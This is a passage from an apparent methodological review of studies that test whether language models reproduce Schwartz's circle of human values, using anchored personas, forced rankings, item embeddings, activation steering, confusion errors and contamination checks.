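The last term averages to zero over all the anchors, so the covariance is ½ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Dividing it by the variance gives:

r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, as in the simplified unfolding model. MDS turns these correlations into a perfect circle.

Rozen and colleagues found something close to this pattern. They lined up the scores from all 19 anchors so that the anchored value was always at position zero, then averaged them. For five of the six models, the averages followed a sine wave. This helps explain why anchoring gave such good maps, but also means that a good map adds little information beyond the wave.

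The prompt names only one value, so the fall-off over the other 18 has to come from the model. A model could follow the instruction by raising the anchored value and leaving the rest unchanged, but that would not produce a circle. The next table compares this with two other ways a model might respond.

| How the model responds to an anchor | r, 1 step apart | r, 2 steps | r, 3 steps | r, 9 steps |
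|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises only the anchored value | −.06 | −.06 | −.06 | −.06 |
| Also raises its two neighbours, by half as much | .61 | .03 | −.16 | −.16 |
| Scores follow a cosine | .95 | .79 | .55 | −.99 |

Every pair of values in the first row has the same correlation, so the data don't favour any order. The reply is therefore right that anchoring alone doesn't force the values into the human order.

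But the second row shows that an ordinal map can place all 19 values in the correct order, with a Stress of 0, even if the model encodes only the two nearest neighbours of each value. The model doesn't need to encode the conflict between power and universalism. The negative correlations between distant values arise because a persona that scores high in one part of the circle has average scores elsewhere. A model might even find the neighbours from similar wording, without encoding how people's priorities vary.

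A map can evidently be good even if the averages don't fall off smoothly all the way round. Gemma 2 9B was the only model whose averages didn't follow a sine wave, yet its maps had squared differences of .10 and .11, among the lowest in the study.

The averaged scores are better evidence of conflict than the maps because they keep falling until the opposite side of the circle, which wouldn't happen if a model raised only its ratings of the values next to the anchor. In the averages, each value also appears once at every distance from the anchor, so the low ratings that models generally give to power can't produce this pattern.

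Averages over 19 anchors can hide failures. A model might handle tradition and stimulation well but treat humility as if it had no neighbouring values, and the average would look only slightly less regular. Publishing one curve per anchor would reveal such failures. Leaving the anchored value out of each curve would also help, because its high score only shows that the model followed the instruction.

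Rozen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the structure from their original training text or from later fine-tuning, but their results can't show which. They note that earlier researchers found values in newspapers and social media, but not necessarily the relations between those values. Texts often present both sides of a dilemma, while individuals tend to settle on one.

#### A fairer human comparison

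Anchoring also gives models an advantage over people, because it produces a sample designed to bring out the structure. The anchors cover the circle evenly, and each gives its persona a strong preference in one direction. Real respondents are spread less evenly, and most have milder preferences.

To make the comparison fairer, a researcher could group the human respondents by the value they rate highest relative to the average person, and take equal numbers from each group. The average ratings in each group would show how far a strong preference for one value predicts ratings of the other 18. A model's anchored personas should then have similar averages.

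Comparing the two correlation matrices directly would probably expose an exaggeration that the published comparison can't detect. Under the cosine pattern, neighbouring values correlate at .95, far higher than in human data. Ordinal MDS uses only the rank order of the correlations, and Procrustes rotation removes differences in the size of the maps. A model could therefore produce exaggerated versions of traditional or ambitious people and still match the human map closely.

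Anchoring also complicates the comparison between prompts, because an anchor gives the model information about the persona's values and a surname gives it almost none. A poor map from surnames may only mean that the model had no good basis for giving Ms. Garcia and Mr. Smith different values. The scores for the five prompts therefore depend on both what the model has learned and how much information each prompt provides.

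### Forced rankings of 140 statements

Zheng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and found much less agreement with people. The 12 models produced 240 rankings of the same 140 moral statements that 35 people had sorted.

To make the human map, they looked for groups of people who had sorted the statements similarly. They found three shared viewpoints: Empathic Protection, which best described 22 people, Civic Decency (eight people), and Liberty and Accountability (five people). Every statement has a score from −4 to 4 for each viewpoint, and these three scores are its coordinates on the map.

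For each model and temperature, the model maps instead used principal component analysis to find the three main ways the ten rankings varied. A statement's coordinates show how strongly it contributed to each.

The table gives some of the results. Agreement between runs is the average correlation between two sorts by the same model. The last column gives the rank correlation between the human and model distances.

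| Model | Temperature | Agreement between runs | Procrustes correlation | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | .473 | .372 | .105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | .599 | .371 | .176 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.7 | .608 | .341 | .106 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | .728 | .186 | .029 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0 | .803 | .237 | .122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | .997 | .065 | −.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 1.000 | Undefined | Undefined |

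The highest Procrustes correlation in the study is GPT-5.1's .372, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in the human map. The highest correlation of distances is DeepSeek-V3's .176. Five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature have no score because the rankings were identical. That leaves 19 scores, although the number of usable combinations in one of the study's robustness checks is 17.

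#### People compared with runs

The human map shows differences between people, while each model's map shows differences between repeated runs of one system. The two maps could therefore differ even if the model and the people had the same priorities. These low scores don't necessarily mean that models organize moral priorities very differently from people.

If a model produces the Empathic Protection ranking every time, apart from a few random slips, it agrees almost perfectly with the largest group of participants. But its map can show only the slips, so the model should score no better than chance.

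Another difference between the maps that Zheng and colleagues compare is that the human map partly reflects each statement's average importance, while the model maps probably don't. In the human map, a statement that all three viewpoints favour has high coordinates on all three axes. The model maps come from principal component analysis. This normally starts by subtracting each statement's average across the rows, which removes its average importance.

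Zheng and colleagues' own figures support the objection. Across the 19 scores, the rank correlation between a model's agreement across runs and its Procrustes correlation with people is −.71. The five combinations with the most variable rankings have the five highest scores. Zheng and colleagues interpret agreement between runs as reliability and similarity to the human map as validity, so they describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as more stable than GPT-5.1 but a poorer match to people. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's rankings had almost no variation to map.

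One of their checks avoids this problem because it compares priorities directly and doesn't require the runs to vary. They correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. Across all 24 combinations, the median of these correlations was only .143 and the maximum was .332.

This result is surprising, given how well models reproduced human priorities on the PVQ-RR. The human sorts may explain part of it. The instructions reserved the lowest column for the most harmful or dangerous principles, yet the Empathic Protection viewpoint puts "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society" there, along with a statement that unequal pay for the same work is unjust.

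Few people would call either principle harmful. Perhaps some participants judged the situation in a statement, such as unequal pay, instead of the principle. Others may have had little choice, because most of the 140 statements are hard to disagree with and eight of them had to go in the bottom column. Leaving out one participant at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did, wouldn't detect a misunderstanding that many participants shared.

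The sample also limits what the human map can represent. Zheng and colleagues recruited the 35 participants through personal networks, and 31 of them were under the age of 35. The participants came from 22 countries, which is a strength, but only six listed English as a native language, and all the statements were in English.

#### Few statements about some values

The study also can't test the value circle, because its statements leave large parts of the circle almost empty. Universalism-concern, which is about justice and equality, accounts for 42 of the 140 statements. Only one statement concerns hedonism, and none concern stimulation, power over resources or humility. A map of these statements can still show how people and models arrange ideas about justice, care and duty.

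This unevenness is understandable in a study of moral judgment, since few people consider excitement a moral duty. Zheng and colleagues used Schwartz's theory to organize the statements and used the 35 participants as the reference, so their scores are not evidence that the 12 models lack the value circle.

### Why the results disagree

The results of Rozen and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues are much closer in the one condition their studies share, in which a model answers repeatedly without a persona. With Rozen and colleagues' basic prompt, GPT-4 matched the human map no better than chance, and no model scored above .76. With Zheng and colleagues' rankings, the scores were low or undefined. Neither study gives good reason to think that random variation between runs reproduces the human structure, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

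The high scores come from personas, particularly those with value anchors. These scores show that a model can predict which values go together in different kinds of people. The two findings are compatible because a model could do this and still give nearly identical answers without a persona.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* provides further evidence that models vary less than people. It put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave less varied answers than the least varied national population.

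That study mainly concerns priorities. It attributes about 92% of the squared distance between models and people to differences in their average values. The remaining 8% mixes differences in spread with differences in correlations, so it doesn't show how closely the structures match. That share may be small only because there is less variation to compare.

Fischer and colleagues' experiment resembles value anchoring because each prompt asked for text about one value. The circle could appear only if the replies also used words for neighbouring values. ChatGPT may have associated neighbouring values with each other, but counting ambiguous words such as "social" is a much cruder way to detect this than asking for ratings. The experiment's poor result on one axis therefore doesn't contradict the good anchored maps.

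The age of the models explains little. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the much newer GPT-5.2 at both temperatures. The scores of .95 and .37 also cannot be compared directly, because they come from different methods and samples. The .95 is based on ratings, with 19 values in two dimensions and a reference sample of more than 53,000 people. The .37 is based on forced rankings, with 140 statements in three dimensions and 35 people.

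Zheng and colleagues' existing data would allow a more even comparison. Each model's average ranking could count as one participant, and the procedure that found the three human viewpoints could be applied to the 12 models. With so few models from only four families, the result would be rough, but both maps would show differences between respondents. A better version would give each model a varied set of personas and process their rankings exactly like the human sorts. A sharp rise in the scores would mean that the original low scores came mainly from using repeated runs as respondents. If the scores stayed low, the models would probably differ from the 35 participants in how they relate these moral principles.

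## Maps made from item wording and internal activations

When a model gives the same answers in every run, there are no correlations to map. A researcher can instead use the long lists of numbers that language models compute for every text they read. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so comparing the lists for two questionnaire items shows how similar the items are to the model. MDS can map these similarities without any answers, personas or repeated runs.

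### Embeddings of the questionnaire items

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. In a study published in conference proceedings in March 2026, Pellert and colleagues used five embedding models to make embeddings of the 57 PVQ-RR items. They averaged the embeddings of the male and female versions of each item. The computation took less than 20 minutes on a 2018 laptop.

The raw embeddings had almost no negative correlations. All 57 items are short sentences about what is important to somebody, and this shared content makes even opposing items look alike. Earlier teams had the same problem with personality questionnaires. One team retrained its model on pairs of contradictory sentences. Another ignored the signs of the correlations, which would make opposite values look similar.

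Pellert and colleagues found a simpler solution, which they call Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials (SQuID). They average the embeddings of all 57 items and subtract the result from each one:

yᵢ − ȳ

Here yᵢ is the embedding of item i and ȳ is the average embedding. They then averaged the three items for each value, correlated the 19 values, and made an ordinal map.

For the best of the five models, the 171 correlations between values correlated .74 with the human ones, so a straight line explains 55% of the variance. After a Procrustes rotation, the model's congruence with the pooled human map was .88 on one axis and .82 on the other, against a conventional cutoff of .85. At least 40 of the 49 human groups matched that map more closely than the model did, with congruence above .90 on both axes.

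The other four models did worse:

| Embedding model | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | .88 | .82 | .77 |
| Gemini Embedding | .72 | .78 | .64 |
| KaLM | .61 | .57 | .67 |
| Jina v3 | .37 | .78 | .67 |
| mpnet-personality | .53 | .26 | .57 |

Two random maps of 19 points would score about .3, so Jina's first axis and mpnet's second are close to chance. The weakest model, mpnet-personality, is also the only one that other researchers had trained on people's answers to personality questionnaires. The main results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of five models, Linq-Embed-Mistral. However, it was already the top open model on a general test of sentence similarity, so there was reason to expect it to do well.

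The alphas in the last column were calculated by treating the numbers in an embedding as if they were people's ratings. Linq's mean alpha is .77, compared with .70 for people and −.05 for random numbers. A high alpha may only mean that the items for a value have similar wording, since three copies of one sentence would have an alpha of 1. Linq's higher alpha therefore doesn't make the embeddings a better measure of values than people's answers. The three items about nature reach .92, compared with .83 in people.

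### Subtracting the average embedding is centring

Pellert and colleagues liken each position in the embedding to a human respondent. Linq's embeddings have 4,096 positions, so the data have the same form as ratings from 4,096 people on 57 items. The average embedding ȳ contains each position's mean over the 57 items, so subtracting it is the same operation as centring each person's ratings.

As with human ratings, centring produces some negative correlations even in random data, so their presence doesn't show that a model represents conflicts between values. Which pairs are negatively correlated is informative, and the correlation of .74 with the human data shows that they are mostly the same pairs as in the human data.

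The subtraction also widens the range of the correlations automatically. In the equal-variance case worked out earlier, it divides the range by 1 − c, where c is the average correlation. On a personality questionnaire, Linq's range grew from .23 to .92, as it would if c were .75. Any set of items that all resemble one another would show a gain, though Pellert and colleagues take the gains on three personality questionnaires as a sign that SQuID works for more than values.

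If the variances are equal, the correlations also keep their order, so an ordinal map would look the same with or without SQuID. SQuID never changes the straight-line distances between embeddings, because subtracting the same vector from two embeddings leaves their difference unchanged. It makes the correlations comparable with centred human ones, but it doesn't add information about values.

### Value directions inside chat models

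An embedding represents the text of an item. Researchers can also examine a chat model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes a reply.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in these activations for each of the ten values. They generated two sets of replies to 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots. They gave the model no special instructions for one set, and for the other they prompted it to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. Each direction was the average activation for replies that expressed the value minus the average for those that didn't.

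This produced an "intrinsic" and a "prompted" direction for each value. The two partly overlapped, so Han and colleagues also calculated a shared axis, the direction that best represents both. In a principal component analysis of the ten shared axes of Qwen2.5-7B, the first two components explained 72.5% of the variance. They would explain only two ninths, or 22%, if the ten axes were at right angles to one another, so the values lie close to a plane.

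A flat arrangement can still have the values in the wrong order. The next table shows how well the ten points fit Schwartz's theoretical circle after a Procrustes rotation. The scores are squared correlations, so 1 is a perfect fit and .294 corresponds to an r of .54.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled value names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .294 | .231 | .170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .244 | .239 | .167 |
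| Llama 3.1 8B | .254 | .247 | .165 |

All three models score higher than the shuffled names, but only Qwen2.5-7B clearly scores higher than random directions. For the other two, the margin over random directions is less than .01 and the confidence intervals overlap. Han and colleagues emphasise the fit for the four broad groups of values, which ranges from .60 to .71. But random directions score .53 to .56 on that test because four points have so few possible orders, so the fit is weak evidence for a circle.

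The values did not form a circle on the axes that separate the intrinsic directions from the prompted ones. The prompt seems to add much the same thing whatever the value is, and Han and colleagues link this shared addition to a general tendency to follow instructions.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, found a clearer pattern. They used 20 values (Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity) and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer. From these they built steering vectors, which shift a model's replies towards a value when added to its activations. They subtracted the average vector, which is again centring, and compared the similarities between the 20 vectors with the cosines of the angles on the theoretical circle.

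In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best method gave a rank correlation of .51, compared with .22 for the raw activations. The successful methods all averaged the differences between the two kinds of answer. Three others optimized a vector or adjustment to produce the desired output. They gave correlations of only .03 to .12, although they steered the model about as well. Evidently, a vector can push a model towards one value without carrying information about the other 19.

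The best correlation fell to .33 in the version trained to follow instructions, which is the kind people chat with. The study calculates its p-values as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, which overstates the certainty, but the difference between the two groups of methods is large. The difference also appears with a second theory, which divides morality into six foundations.

### Values that models confuse

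A third kind of similarity data is how often a model mislabels one value as another. If it often labels texts about tradition as conformity, we can infer that it treats the two values as similar.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked which value each text expressed. The prompt named the values but did not define them. Across 20 models, 68% of the answers were correct.

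In the 6,153 errors, the wrong label tended to be close to the correct one on the circle. The table compares these errors with those expected if each model made the same number of mistakes and kept its preference for certain labels, but otherwise chose the wrong labels at random.

| Wrong label is | Share of errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour of the correct value | 50.9% | 24.4% |
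| Two to four steps away | 42.7% | 64.8% |
| The opposite value | 6.4% | 10.8% |

One recurring exception was labelling achievement as self-direction, which is three steps away. GLM-4.7-Flash did this with 41% of the achievement texts. More than half of all errors crossed a boundary between the broad groups, because neighbouring values can belong to different groups.

Turning these errors into a map takes some care because many of them ran mostly in one direction, while a distance must be the same both ways. Models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. Averaging the two figures gives about 16%, the same as for stimulation and hedonism, which models confused almost equally in both directions.

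Part of the imbalance comes from models choosing "universalism" too rarely whatever the text. A formula that psychologists use for confused letters and sounds removes this kind of bias:

s = √( (p_UB × p_BU) / (p_UU × p_BB) )

Here p_UB is the share of universalism texts labelled as benevolence, p_UU is the share labelled correctly, and so on. A model's bias towards a label multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so it cancels out. For these two values, s = √((.295 × .029)/(.475 × .818)) = .15. If the models couldn't distinguish the two values, s would be 1. Calculating s for all 45 pairs of values would produce a table that MDS can map.

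The best human comparison would be a map of the labels that people confuse with each other. Two annotators labelled every text in the study and disagreed on 37.6% of them, so the data for a rough version already exist.

### The objection that the circle is only word meaning

Recognising the value in a text tests whether a model understands the text, not whether it cares about that value. The same objection applies to embeddings, and it has force mainly because the meanings of the values form a circle, at least roughly.

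In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to judge how similar values are in meaning, rather than how important they are. They ran seven studies with different tasks and compared each resulting map with Schwartz's circle.

| Study | Task | Participants | Procrustes correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
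| 1 | Rate the similarity of 16 SVS items | 109 | .86 |
| 2 | Rate the similarity of the ten values | 111 British, 69 Brazilian | .89, .92 |
| 3 | Compare 57 items with the ten values | 156 | .80 |
| 4 | Compare 57 items with the four broad groups | 107 | .68 |
| 5 | Place 57 items on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 British, 86 Brazilian | .73, .72 |
| 6 | Sort 57 items into piles | 129 | .49 |
| 7 | Arrange 57 items on a screen | 152 | .71 |

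In the studies with single items, all items from a broad group shared one point in the target, so even a perfect circle would have scored below 1. Study 5 is weaker evidence because participants first read a summary of the theory. In study 6, people mostly separated personal values from social ones, but not growth from self-protection. Still, the direct ratings in study 2 match the circle very well.

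The seventh study is the most relevant here because the same 152 people also rated how important each item was to them. The map of meanings and the map of importance had a Procrustes correlation of .74. A model that captured only the meanings of the words could therefore produce a map fairly close to the human one. Pellert and colleagues' embeddings did slightly better, but their map used averages of three items, which are less noisy than single items, so the difference doesn't show that embeddings capture more than meaning.

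The problem extends beyond values. *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for analysing item wording, reviews studies in which grouping the items of established psychological scales by meaning largely recovered the factors the scales' designers intended.

### Replies to the objection

Meaning and motivation are hard to separate even in people. Someone judging how similar power and universalism are may well think about what power-seekers do to other people. The judgment is then partly about motives, which would make a map of such judgments resemble the map of importance. Coelho and colleagues conclude that the structures of meaning and motivation are both distinct and convergent.

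They also cite an earlier study by Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, in which the similarity in meaning between two values correlated only −.26 with the difference in their importance. People tend to give similar ratings to values with similar meanings, but the tendency is weak. Similarity in meaning can therefore explain much of the average map without being a good predictor of one person's priorities.

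The objection matters little for the claim that a model knows which values tend to go together in people. A model that learned this from word meanings could still use it to play a believable traditionalist. The objection is much more serious for the claim that the values guide the model's own behaviour, because something can contain the meanings without having any motives, as a dictionary does.

For people, evidence from outside the questionnaire supports the circle of values. In Schwartz's example, the correlations between religiosity and each value follow the order of the values around the circle, which similar item wording can't easily explain. The equivalent evidence for models would come from their behavior.

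When Han, Lim and colleagues added the intrinsic directions to Qwen2.5-7B's activations, its PVQ scores for the chosen value rose by an average of 1.74 points on the six-point scale. Steering also affected choices in a set of text adventure games, where steering towards power increased power-seeking and rule violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

However, the researchers chose which direction to add and how strongly, so the experiment shows that a representation of power can influence behaviour, but not how much the model relies on it when nothing is added. The intrinsic directions may also contain a lot of information about topic. Replies that express security probably answer questions about locks, insurance and illness more often than other replies do, so part of the difference between the two averages would be a difference in topic.

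### Whether models have seen the questionnaire

Schwartz's questionnaires are on the internet, along with thousands of papers that explain the circle. A model could have learned the structure from those papers, in which case a circular map would show only that its training data included descriptions of the theory.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the PVQ40. (Jongwook Han is also the first author of the study on value directions.) The models assigned items to the right dimension with an average score of .94 out of 1. They could also adjust their answers to reach a requested score, with an average error of 0.45 points, compared with about two points for guessing.

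Neither result requires memory, because anyone who understands the item about never annoying other people can guess that it measures conformity and work out which answer would give a high score.

Asking a model for an item by its number is a better test of memory. The models' attempts had an average similarity of .31 to the real items, about the same as a plain definition of the dimension (.32), so on average they recalled nothing specific. But GPT-5 reached .56, and it filled in the missing keyword in 79% of items, compared with an average of 39%. The PVQ40 showed stronger signs of exposure than two of the other questionnaires. Memorised items are therefore a realistic concern with the strongest models, and less of one with small or older models.

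Pellert and colleagues accept that their models may have been trained on the PVQ-RR, but doubt that it matters much, because they never told the models that they wanted to reconstruct the value circle. This argument isn't fully convincing, because if the training data often places universalism next to benevolence, a model's embeddings of the items could reflect that without any hint in the prompt. Exposure to the theory may matter more than exposure to the items, and testing whether a model can recall individual items can't detect it.

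### How to separate the explanations

The simplest step is to use the data that Coelho and colleagues have published. For each of the 1,596 pairs of SVS items in study 7, a researcher can calculate how similar people find the two items and how strongly their importance ratings correlate. The most useful pairs are those that are high on one measure and low on the other.

Suppose a model's similarities correlate at .80 with people's judgments of meaning, and those judgments correlate at .60 with the importance data. If the model's similarities reflected only meaning, they should correlate at about .80 × .60 = .48 with importance. A correlation of .65 would suggest that they also reflect something else. The judgments of meaning would have to be precise, though, because noise in them would lower the expected correlation and exaggerate how much else the model's similarities reflect. The significance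 test should shuffle the item names.

New items would reduce the influence of memorised ones. They should describe what people do, without naming values, and should break the usual link between wording and motive. For example, one portrait could show a woman cooking her grandmother's soup as the family always has, and another a woman changing the recipe because she is bored with it. The wording is nearly the same, but the first portrait expresses tradition and the second stimulation. A third portrait, of a man who takes a new route to work every day, shares almost no words with the second but expresses the same value. If a model's map puts the two soup portraits together, the map reflects their wording.

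Even a good result on this test could come from knowledge of the theory, because a model might recognise tradition in the first portrait and recall where it lies on the circle. Separating knowledge from motivation requires changing one value and measuring the effect on the others. A researcher could train a model to prefer novelty in one narrow task, such as suggesting recipes, and then measure its choices in unrelated tasks where following a rule has some disadvantage. Schwartz's account predicts that the model will become less willing to follow the rule, although the training never mentioned rules. If the model has only learned what the words mean, its behaviour in the unrelated tasks has no particular reason to change.

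Abootorabi and colleagues did something similar with steering. Pushing a model towards one value raised its accuracy on compatible values and lowered it on opposing ones, and the effect was more consistent for methods whose vectors fitted the circle better. But texts about compatible values also tend to use similar words, which could have caused the effect. Repeating the experiment with choices that share no vocabulary with the texts used to build the vectors would show whether they did.
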